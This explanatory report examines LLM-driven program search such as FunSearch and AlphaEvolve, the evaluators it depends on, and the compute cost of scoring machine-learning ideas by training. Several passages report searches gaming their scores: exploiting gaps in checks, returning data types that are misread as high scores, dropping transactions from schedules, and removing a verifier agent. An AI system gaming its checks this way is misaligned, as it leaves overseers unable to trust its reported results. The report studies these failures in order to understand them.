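# Cost and noise of evaluating machine learning ideas as a limit on automated program search

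## What is automated program search, and what does it need from a score?

In automated program search, a computer system tries to solve a problem by proposing programs, running each one to get a score, and using the scores to choose what to try next. The method grew out of genetic programming, an older technique that changes code by random mutation and keeps the variants that score well. Genetic programming requires someone to design the permitted mutations, often separately for each problem. In the newer systems, a large language model proposes the changes instead, because it has learned from its training data what working code usually looks like. Google DeepMind built two prominent examples, FunSearch in 2023 and its successor AlphaEvolve in 2025, and both have improved on published results in mathematics.

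A candidate is a program or idea that the search proposes for scoring. The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate and returns its score without human judgement. Whether an automated program search could do machine learning research depends mostly on the evaluator.

### How the loop works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which is designed for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. The user states the problem as code, centered on a function named `evaluate` that takes a proposed solution and returns a number. That number has to reflect everything the user wants from a solution. The user also writes a skeleton, a program that does the routine work and leaves one function for the search to rewrite. The starting version of that function can be trivial, such as one that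 returns zero for every input.

In each cycle, the system draws two earlier versions of the open function from its store and copies them into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, labelled version 0 and version 1. It then adds the header of a version 2, and the language model writes the body. (The model was Codey, a Google model for writing code, with no extra training on the problems.) An evaluator puts the new function into the skeleton, runs the whole program and calls `evaluate` on the output. If the program crashes, exceeds its time or memory limit or produces invalid output, the system discards it. Otherwise the system stores the program with its score and may use it in a later prompt.

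The store, which the paper calls the programs database, is divided into separate populations called islands, because a single population easily gets stuck on variations of one mediocre idea. The published settings use ten islands, and each prompt draws from only one. Every four hours the system empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

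Within an island, programs that earn identical scores on all test inputs form a cluster. The system picks cluster i with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where sᵢ is the cluster's score and T is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the choice favours the leaders. T starts at 0.1. At that value a cluster one point ahead of another is e¹⁰ times as likely to supply the next prompt, or about 22,000 times. Small differences in score therefore have very large consequences for what the search tries next.

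A decent model guessing many times may not be enough without the rest of the search system. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports what happened when parts of FunSearch were removed one at a time on a hard combinatorial problem. The full system reached the target in two of five runs. No run reached it when the model worked only from the starting prompt and never saw the programs that had scored well, or when the skeleton was removed.

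### A worked case: cap sets

A cap set is a collection of vectors of length n, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three add up to zero. Each coordinate is added separately and wraps round at three, so 1 + 2 = 0. The card game Set uses the four-dimensional version. Each card has four features with three possible values, a "set" is three cards that add to zero, and the most cards one can lay out without a set is 20. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n, and mathematicians know the exact answer only up to n = 6.

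In two dimensions the vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, so the evaluator returns 4. Adding (2,2) breaks the cap set because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) sum to zero modulo 3. The evaluator then returns no score, and the search discards the candidate.

Eight dimensions give 3⁸ = 6,561 vectors. The skeleton calls the open function, `priority`, on each vector and sorts the vectors by the results. It then goes through them in order, adding each one to the set unless it would complete a forbidden triple with two vectors already in the set. So the language model writes only the rule for which vectors to try first. In the code that Romera-Paredes and colleagues print, `evaluate` then checks the finished set again and returns its size.

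This check is exact because any two distinct vectors have exactly one third vector that would bring their sum to zero. A computer can go through all 130,816 pairs in a set of 512 vectors using whole-number arithmetic, with no sampling or estimates, so the same set always gets the same score. The score is also the quantity that mathematicians care about, since a verified cap set of 512 vectors proves that the largest one has at least 512. Finding such a set is much harder than checking it. *X-evolve* (2025), which describes a later search system of the same family, puts the number of possibilities for a brute-force search at about 10⁷⁷⁹.

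FunSearch found a cap set of size 512 in dimension 8, where the largest previously known had size 496. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. That low rate reflects the search, whose random draws differ from run to run. It casts no doubt on the score, because a valid set found in one run remains valid however many other runs fail.

An exact score also lets tiny gains count without a significance test. For example, mathematicians track how fast cap sets grow with dimension through a constant called the capacity. FunSearch raised the best lower bound on it from 2.2180 to 2.2202, and *X-evolve* gives 2.2203.

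### Four demands on a score

Cap sets suit automated program search unusually well, and the number of scores the search uses helps show which of their properties it depends on. Romera-Paredes and colleagues needed on the order of a million samples from the language model for their results. They typically ran 15 samplers, which generate code with the model, alongside 150 evaluators on ordinary CPUs. For the hard problem in the experiments that removed parts of the system, the supplement gives about two million programs, two days and an estimated $800 to $1,400 of rented computing. That is less than a tenth of a cent per candidate, including the language model, and roughly 14 seconds of one evaluator's time.

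Nobody can grade a million programs by hand, so at such volumes the score has to be automatic. AlphaEvolve uses fewer candidates, but Google Cloud's current documentation, *Quantify the optimization target*, still rules out any target for which a person must judge the quality of each solution. It suggests instead that an expert compare pairs of outputs, and that a statistical model fitted to predict the expert's choices be used as the evaluator. The documentation warns against asking a language model to grade candidates directly during the search, because such grades are slow, noisy and easy to game.

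The score also has to be quick to compute. If each of those two million programs had taken an hour to evaluate, the same machines would have needed more than 500 days. The total computation is the amount per score times the number of scores, so a search that needs fewer scores can spend more on each. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison from the original AlphaEvolve paper, in which FunSearch used millions of samples and needed evaluations of at most 20 minutes on one CPU, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and can spend hours on an evaluation, in parallel and on specialised chips. Google Cloud still advises users to keep each evaluation to about ten minutes or less, so that the search keeps progressing.

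Scores need to be repeatable because the selection rule can amplify small differences between them. If two programs are equally good but chance adds one point to the first one's score, a search at a temperature of 0.1 will draw on the first about 22,000 times as often, and its descendants will fill the island. Variation that does not come from a candidate's quality is called score noise. Its harm depends on the effect size, which is the true difference in score that an idea makes. A point of noise matters little if good ideas are worth fifty points, but a great deal if they are worth half a point. The errors don't simply cancel out, because the search keeps the highest scores, and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate its candidate's quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Google Cloud therefore tells users to compute the score deterministically, so that the same candidate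 always gets the same number.

A score must be faithful to what the user wants. Even an automatic, inexpensive and perfectly repeatable score can reward the wrong thing. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found what they call a "cheating phenomenon". For instance, when the evaluator tested a condition such as positivity only at selected points, the search could find constructions that exploited the gaps between them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes a cruder exploit, in which a candidate returns an unexpected type of data that the evaluation function wrongly treats as a high score.

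A score can also be unfaithful simply because it covers only a sample of the problems the user cares about. In FunSearch's other main problem, bin packing, a rule must assign items of various sizes to bins as they arrive, using as few bins as possible. The evaluator counts the bins exactly, but only for a batch of sample problems, and the user wants a rule that packs well on problems outside the batch. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore had to test the winning rule on separate benchmark sets, including much larger problems than any in the search. The rule carried over to these sets. On the largest of the four standard sets, it used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for best fit, a common rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it.

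The FunSearch paper's criteria for a suitable problem only partly overlap with these four demands. It lists an efficient evaluator, a "rich" score that measures degrees of improvement rather than just pass or fail, and a skeleton with one part to isolate. Theorem proving does not qualify, because it is unclear how to give an attempted proof a rich enough score. The list omits repeatability and faithfulness, probably because both are almost automatic in problems like cap sets. Richness does matter. Georgiev and colleagues, for example, had more success with a puzzle about touching cylinders once they scored the distances between cylinders instead of counting contacts. But richness is not the main difficulty in machine learning, because the usual measure of success there is already a finely graded number.

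### When the score comes from training a model

Many ideas in machine learning concern how to build or train a model, such as a new architecture, a new rule for updating the parameters, or a different mix of data. The obvious evaluator for such an idea carries out a training run, which fits a model's parameters to data once, from start to finish, under a given recipe. It then measures the validation loss, which is the model's average prediction error on data kept out of training. Lower is better. The data are kept separate because a model can do well on examples it was trained on by memorising them. The separate benchmarks in bin packing serve the same purpose.

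Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Training the same recipe with a different seed gives a somewhat different validation loss. Using the same seed for every candidate makes the scores repeatable, but each score still depends partly on the luck of that seed, unlike the score of a cap set.

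If a full training run costs too much, researchers can use a proxy, a cheaper test such as a smaller or shorter run. For any expensive target, Google Cloud similarly suggests running a quick check on every candidate and the full evaluation only on promising ones. But a proxy may not faithfully predict the result of the full evaluation. In machine learning, the particular worry is scale transfer, which is whether an idea that helps in small runs also helps in large ones.

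The same documentation still lists model training among the accepted ways to produce a score, provided that the user scores each candidate on held-out data and checks the winners again. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* includes a tutorial in which the search adjusts the settings for fine-tuning Gemma, an open language model from Google, on rented graphics processors. A training run can therefore serve as an automatic score, but it is much less clear whether it can be cheap, repeatable and faithful enough.

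### Fixed search loops and experiment-planning agents

In a fixed search loop, people set the steps of a program search in advance and the model only supplies proposals. FunSearch works this way. People decided how it picks earlier programs, how it lays out the prompt and when it resets an island. The language model only fills in a function body, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that it uses little context about the problem when it does so. AlphaEvolve is also a fixed search loop, although Google calls it an agent. It rewrites whole files and works from much fuller prompts, but it repeats the same cycle of proposal, score and selection. Georgiev and colleagues describe letting it choose its own search settings as a future step.

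An experiment-planning agent decides which experiments to run and in what order, how to interpret the results, and when to stop. It might repeat a surprising result under a new seed, or run a test only to find out why the last one failed. Some systems fall in between, such as the one presented in *CVEvolve* (2026), which develops algorithms for processing scientific data. The user describes the metric in ordinary language, and the agent writes the evaluation code, looks up earlier results, inspects the outputs and works through several kinds of search move.

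In the FunSearch project, people did some of the work that a planning agent would have to do. The first search for a better bound on the cap set capacity raised it from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed that it treated the coordinates in a highly symmetric way, and rewrote the skeleton so that the search considered only symmetric constructions. The narrower search raised the bound to 2.2202, so about four fifths of the total gain came after the researchers changed the experiment.

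If machine learning research met all four demands, this sort of planning might be unnecessary. A laboratory could write an evaluator, run a fixed search loop over a million ideas about architectures and training rules, and keep the winners. A tool that makes no plans of its own might then automate much of the field. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that such systems reach only domains that have evaluators. If scores in machine learning turn out to take a lot of compute, to be noisy and to depend on the scale of the test, a search that needs a million of them will be impractical, and the case for a system that chooses its experiments more carefully becomes at least plausible. The answer may differ across the field, since some of its problems do not require a training run.

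## Which parts of machine learning already have a cheap, exact score?

An idea can improve machine learning by making a fixed computation run faster or by changing what a model learns. If an engineer rewrites the code that multiplies two matrices during training, the new code should return the same product as the old code, so an evaluator can compare the outputs and time both versions within seconds. A new architecture or a new rule for updating the parameters is meant to produce a different model, so it has no reference output of this kind, and only a training run shows whether the new model is better.

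Google's descriptions of AlphaEvolve mention both. Laurynas Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, announced the system's general release on Google Cloud with examples ranging from designing a microchip to optimising a training architecture for a large model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that introduced the system, uses an image classifier to illustrate a score that comes from training. However, none of its engineering results changes what a model learns.

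### Faster code for the same computation

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a particular kind of chip. To multiply large matrices, a kernel cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that picks tile sizes for a kernel used in training Gemini, Google's family of language models. The score was the kernel's running time on real TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, ran the search on half of them and tested the best rule on the other half. The evaluator did not need to check that the product was correct, because tile sizes do not change the mathematical operation. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

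The second figure is so much smaller because this kernel takes up little of the training time. If a kernel accounts for a fraction f of the total and becomes s times as fast, the new total as a share of the old one is

1 − f + f/s

With s = 1.23 and a new total of 0.99, f is roughly 0.05, so even if the kernel took no time at all, Gemini's training would be only about 5% shorter. One percent of a very large training budget is still a lot of money, and a laboratory can speed up other kernels the same way, but no amount of search can save more time on a kernel than the kernel already takes.

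AlphaEvolve also sped up attention, the operation through which a transformer relates the parts of its input to one another. It edited code that a compiler had already optimised, and the score was the running time of the whole attention module on GPUs. Because edits at this level can easily break the calculation, the evaluator ran each candidate and the original code on random inputs and compared the results. Random tests can miss a rare input that causes an error, so human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The central kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster.

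In Google's data centres, a system called Borg assigns jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory may have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve wrote a few lines of arithmetic that rank the machines available for each job, and a simulator scored the rule on past workloads. The rule cannot produce an invalid assignment, because Borg first narrows the list to machines that can run the job. After testing the rule on more recent workloads, Google deployed it everywhere, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The simulator was a proxy for the real data centres, and in this case measurements after deployment confirmed its results.

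The white paper's result on chip design is less impressive. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU to reduce the circuit's area and power. The change had to pass verification, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the saving, and they report that software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently, so the chip would probably have had it anyway.

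In the paper's work on matrix multiplication, the score is a count of multiplications instead of a time. The usual method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Each method corresponds to a way of writing a particular three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple terms, one per multiplication. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that look for shorter sums. The evaluator ran each program from several random seeds, then recorded the lowest number of terms and how many of the runs reached it. It also rounded the entries to whole or half numbers, so that a solution had to be exact. The search found a method with 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, and it improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes in all. A lower count doesn't guarantee faster code, since additions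 and moving data also take time.

### A test case with stricter checks

Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, used AlphaEvolve to speed up fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them but is orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation. The evaluator ran each candidate on a TPU and scored it by its measured running time. With 100 chips in parallel, the search took less than 24 hours. It cut the time for bootstrapping, a central operation in one encryption scheme, from 10 milliseconds to 4. It also made two operations in another scheme 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast as the experts' code.

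Running times vary slightly between measurements, so they are not exact in the way a count is. But an evaluator can quickly average away most of the variation, since a thousand repetitions of a 4-millisecond operation take only four seconds. Ensuring that the faster program still does the same job is harder. For bootstrapping, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the output and compared it with the expected answer. For the other scheme, it used a hidden set of inputs with known outputs.

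The largest single gain came when AlphaEvolve removed a step that converted some numbers to 8-bit integers, which cut the time from 6.29 to 3.35 milliseconds. The edit is safe because those numbers always lie between 0 and 255, a range that the existing number format handles. With larger numbers, the same edit might have introduced errors that the tests would need to catch. Gorantala and colleagues still have a programmer review the winning code before it enters the library, because they consider it an unsolved research problem to prove automatically that two such programs always agree.

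### Which systems problems suit the method?

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried program search on 11 problems from computer systems research, which covers networks, databases and the software that runs large models. They mostly used OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve's main ideas. Each search took 40 minutes to 12 hours and cost $20 or less.

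One of their best results concerns mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into sub-networks called experts that run on different GPUs. Some experts receive more work than others, so an algorithm has to redistribute them as demand changes. The evaluator was a 168-line simulation, and its score combined how evenly the work was spread with how quickly the algorithm ran. A public version of the algorithm took about 540 milliseconds, and unpublished code from a leading AI laboratory took 19.6. The search produced one that took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the work equally well. (The paper's summary table is more modest and credits the search with only a twofold gain over the laboratory's code.)

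Cheng and colleagues conclude that the method suits problems where the change is confined to a small piece of code, such as a scheduler or a load balancer. It should also be easy to tell which of two solutions performs better and whether both do the same job. That excludes arbitrary rewrites of database queries, because no general procedure can verify that two queries are equivalent. Each evaluation also has to be fast and cheap, which they say rules out large-scale training across thousands of GPUs.

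Their work on compressing a model's parameters is a borderline case. Compression requires no training, but it changes the model's predictions, so the evaluator cannot just check for identical outputs. For each candidate, it had to compress a whole language model with about a billion parameters and then measure how well the model still predicted text. The search took 12 hours for 200 candidates, whereas several of the other searches got through 100 in about an hour. According to the appendix, it reduced storage from 2.64 to 2.49 bits per parameter with almost no change in prediction quality, but the summary table lists quality as 14.2% worse than the baseline. The search only adjusted the numerical settings of a rule that people had written. This is a single case, but it suggests that scores take longer to compute and are harder to interpret once a candidate changes the model's behaviour,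 even if no training is needed.

### Exact scores for the wrong thing

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from database scheduling of a score that is exact but doesn't reliably measure success at the task. The task is to order a batch of transactions to minimize the total running time, or makespan, and the score is 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan). One program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result, by scheduling only one of the 100 transactions in each of three workloads.

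The flaw was in the evaluator's validity check, which confirmed only that the schedule was a rearrangement of whatever transactions it contained, so a list with one transaction would pass. The arithmetic was correct, since the program's makespan was 46 and 1,000,000 / (46 + 1) rounds to 21,277.

A less extreme version of the same exploit may be more worrying because it is harder to spot. Anyone would suspect a mistake in a score of 21,277, but the best program from another search method scored 4,973, which is 13% above the 4,386 scored by the best program that scheduled every transaction. That improvement could easily pass for progress, even though the program had dropped about 45 transactions from one workload.

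A check that all 100 transactions appear in the schedule would have rejected both programs. Oved and colleagues credit the benchmark to Cheng and colleagues, who had given a very similar example of something easy to verify, that a load balancer schedules all its tasks. Even when a property is easy to verify, someone has to think of checking it.

Cheng and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they evolved a team of AI agents that write software together. The score penalised several kinds of failure, including failures by the agent that verified the others' work. A search that could change the team's membership removed the verifying agent. The new team completed 30% of its programming tasks, compared with 40% for the original team.

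Larger searches are more likely to find such loopholes. Only two of the 40 searches with the method that produced the score of 21,277 found the one-transaction trick. At that rate, one search would have a 5% chance of finding it, and three searches would have about a 15% chance.

### Does the choice of search method matter?

Oved and colleagues came across the exploit while testing how researchers compare search methods. They ran OpenEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for selecting programs; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes. All three used the same language model and the same evaluators. The five tasks were transaction scheduling, placing language models on GPUs (PRISM), copying data cheaply between cloud regions (Cloudcast), and two geometry problems. Each method ran 40 independent searches of 200 iterations each on every task, for 8,000 proposals per method per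 task and 120,000 in total.

With all the results on record, they could calculate what a smaller study would have found. Let m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ … ≤ m₄₀ be the best scores from the 40 searches, in ascending order. If a researcher runs only k searches and keeps the best result, the expected score is

Σⱼ mⱼ · C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(40, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1 this is the average of the 40 scores, and for k = 40 it is the highest. The table gives both values for each method, and higher is better throughout.

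| Task | AdaEvolve | EvoX | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 26.285 → 26.788 | 26.254 → 26.256 | 26.240 → 26.256 |
| Cloudcast (thousandths) | 1.50 → 1.59 | 1.19 → 1.82 | 1.33 → 1.52 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4,766 → 21,277 | 4,255 → 4,386 | 4,229 → 4,973 |
| Packing circles in a square | 2.6137 → 2.6358 | 2.6141 → 2.6360 | 2.5472 → 2.6234 |
| Spreading points in a triangle (hundredths) | 3.039 → 3.498 | 2.955 → 3.523 | 2.931 → 3.388 |

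On Cloudcast, EvoX is the worst method with one search and the best with 40. It also overtakes AdaEvolve on the triangle problem. The reordering in transaction scheduling is weaker evidence, because OpenEvolve passes EvoX only with the program that drops transactions. AdaEvolve's lead there with a single search may also be an artefact. If both of its exploiting searches scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last. The order hardly changes on the remaining two tasks. Clear reversals on two of the five tasks are enough to make a comparison based on one search per method unreliable.

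The best way to divide a budget also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four searches of 196 iterations each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 searches of 22 iterations each. Oved and colleagues have no way to predict the best division.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests whether program search needs elaborate selection rules by comparing two simpler methods with an open-source system called ShinkaEvolve. In the first, a language model writes many programs independently and the best one is kept. In the second, the model writes a batch of programs, is given a random selection of those that ran without errors, and writes a new batch. Neither method uses scores to decide what to try next. On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, with a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling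 matched or beat ShinkaEvolve four times and the batch method did so six times. Both methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten tasks that involved writing heuristics for hard optimisation problems.

Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, and *Evolution or Illusion?* found that kind of comparison unreliable. The simple methods also fell far short of AlphaEvolve on one problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. They found arrangements of 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve found 593, probably with a much larger budget. On the same problem, Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse when the model was given only the starting program. Showing the model earlier attempts therefore seems to help on at least some problems, as it did for FunSearch, but the case for complicated rules about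 which attempts to show is weaker.

Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches with noisy scores. They searched for scaffolds, which are fixed sequences of calls to a language model, and scored them on a small set of mathematics questions. On new questions, the scaffolds selected by both the simple and the elaborate search methods did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. This was no longer the case when the researchers re-tested the most promising scaffolds on more questions before choosing.

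When scores were exact, how people set up the problem often mattered more than the search method. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

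This sort of preparation can take much longer than the search. Cheng and colleagues typically spent a few hours to a few days on prompts, evaluators and experimental set-ups, and their reported running times exclude this work. The mathematicians and other experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

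## What does it cost to score an idea by training a model?

If an idea changes what a model learns, scoring it usually means training a model, and the cost depends mainly on the model's size and the amount of data. For transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, a common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter for about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. This estimate leaves out some smaller computations but is accurate enough for a budget.

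The running time is the number of operations divided by the chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, has a theoretical peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, but it runs well below that speed because moving data takes time. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak, one GPU can train a model with 124 million parameters on 3 billion tokens in 5,580 seconds, or about an hour and a half. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the typical price of an H100 at $2 an hour, so the run costs about $3. The table repeats the calculation for two larger models. Its last column multiplies the cost by a million, roughly the number of samples that FunSearch needed.

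| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours per run | Cost per run | Cost of a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 3 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.55 | $3 | $3 million |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 | $167 | $167 million |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 410,000 | $820,000 | $820 billion |

A FunSearch candidate cost less than a tenth of a cent, so even the smallest training run in the table is thousands of times as expensive. Each of these models trains on 20 to 24 tokens per parameter, so the training data grow roughly in proportion to the model's size, and the cost grows roughly with the square of that size. A model 70 times as large therefore costs about 4,900 times as much to train.

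Actual costs would probably be higher. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that ordinary training achieves only 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. At that rate, every run in the table would cost 1.2 to 2.7 times as much. Training each candidate under several random seeds to reduce score noise would multiply the cost again by the number of seeds.

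### Waiting for results

A thousand of the smallest runs cost about $3,100 whether one GPU completes them in two months or a thousand GPUs complete them in an hour and a half. A laboratory can also split a single large run across many GPUs. With a thousand GPUs and no loss of efficiency, the 70-billion-parameter run takes 17 days. But a run that tests an idea based on an earlier run's result cannot start until the earlier run has finished. A sequence of 20 of these 17-day runs would take 340 days, and more GPUs would shorten it only if each run could be split further.

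Waiting matters for program search because it builds each prompt from earlier results. If each of FunSearch's 150 evaluators had one GPU, a million of the smallest training runs would take about 430 days. With 15,000 GPUs, the search would take a little over four days and cost the same, but 15,000 candidates would be in training at any moment, and the language model would have to write new proposals without those candidates' scores in its prompt. Running more candidates in parallel can therefore shorten the search but make each result less useful for guiding it.

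At the largest scale, the length of training runs may limit research even if money does not. Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that training runs can take three months or more, which would allow at most four in a row per year. Laboratories can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving an already trained model or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either approach can go.

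### Ideas that cost less, or more, to test

A new prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so testing it only requires running the model on some sample tasks. That takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, and far fewer tokens. For example, a test with 500 questions of 2,000 tokens each takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations on a model with 70 billion parameters, or about six minutes of GPU time at the speed assumed above. Running a model usually uses a chip less efficiently than training, but even at a tenth of that speed the test takes about one GPU-hour, compared with 410,000 for training the model from scratch. Testing an agent scaffold takes more compute in proportion to the number of calls it makes.

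Small fine-tunes, which continue training a finished model on a small set of new data, are also affordable. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take about 2.9 GPU-hours and cost roughly $6, about as much as training two very small models from scratch.

Long reinforcement learning runs are far more expensive. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. Generating the attempts uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% of peak speed in their main text, but 1% to 10% in their appendix. For OpenAI's o-series, a family of reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training used between 1% and 30% as many operations as training the underlying model. A reinforcement learning run that took 10% of the operations in the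 table's largest case and reached 10% of peak speed would need about 165,000 GPU-hours and cost $330,000, so a search could afford very few of them.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Leading laboratories spend much more on experiments than on training the models they release. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Press reports of documents for investors gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and so counted $2 billion for 2024. The total is approximate because the documents dated from September and included projections for the last quarter.

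Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The rest did not all go to testing ideas, since it also covers synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of computation is probably smaller than their share of spending.

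Still, these figures give a rough limit on brute-force search. At $2 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's other $4.5 billion would have paid for 27 million training runs at 1 billion parameters, but only about 5,500 at 70 billion. Training a million candidates would have used about 4% of the money at the smaller size and cost 180 times the whole amount at the larger. Assuming 20 training tokens per parameter, the money would have covered a million candidates of up to about 5 billion parameters each.

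Budgets have grown since then. Epoch AI projects about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025 and reports that the company committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026. But because the cost of a run grows with the square of the model's size, ten times the money would raise the limit only from 5 billion parameters to about 16 billion. Reducing the number of candidates helps much more. A search with a thousand candidates, closer to what AlphaEvolve uses, would cost about $820 million at 70 billion parameters and $167,000 at 1 billion. A university group with $100,000 could afford about 600 runs at 1 billion parameters.

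### Can research labour replace compute?

A laboratory without the compute for a million experiments might choose its experiments more carefully. If good researchers, human or AI, can find with 20 well-chosen runs what a crude search finds with a million, then research labour can replace a great deal of compute. But if every promising idea needs a lot of compute to test, however carefully it was chosen, extra researchers will mostly wait for GPUs. Which of these is true matters for forecasts of AI progress, because AI systems may soon supply research labour much faster than factories can supply chips.

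Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A firm that minimises its costs will then use σ% more compute per worker. If σ is zero, the firm needs the two in a fixed ratio, like one driver per lorry. Above 1, economists call the inputs substitutes, and below 1 they call them complements. A standard formula, with compute K and labour L both set to 1 today, gives the pace of research as

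R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed, the pace can then never exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times today's.

| σ | Fastest possible pace, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Small differences in σ just below 1 therefore matter enormously, and the available estimates are nowhere near precise enough to distinguish them.

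Researchers at Epoch AI originally argued for a compute bottleneck by pointing to American manufacturing, where one estimate puts σ at about 0.7. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives several reasons to doubt that this figure applies to AI research. Such estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but automated research might increase labour a thousandfold or more. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. A washing machine factory also has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment or stopping a bad one early. Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, mainly because conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour made a low limit on the pace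 of research seem implausible.

That argument is reasonable but rests largely on intuition. Even within Forethought's range, compute can hold research back a good deal. With a thousand times today's labour and the same compute, the formula gives a pace about 10 times today's if σ is 0.83, and 32 times if σ is 1. Even a tenfold acceleration would be extraordinary, though. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software progress could multiply effective training compute (hardware combined with better algorithms) by at least 100,000 within a year on existing hardware.

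### Why the direct estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, for AI research. They used 27 observations of wages, staff numbers, compute prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they measured the compute input as raw computation, the estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. When they measured it as the number of experiments close in size to the largest current models, the estimate was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

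The results differ because, over the decade, computation became much cheaper relative to wages while frontier experiments became more expensive. Firms bought so much more computation that wages fell as a share of their spending, as expected in the raw-compute version if firms can replace labour with compute. Frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than chip prices fell. Firms still devoted a larger share of their spending to these experiments, as would be expected if they had no good alternative.

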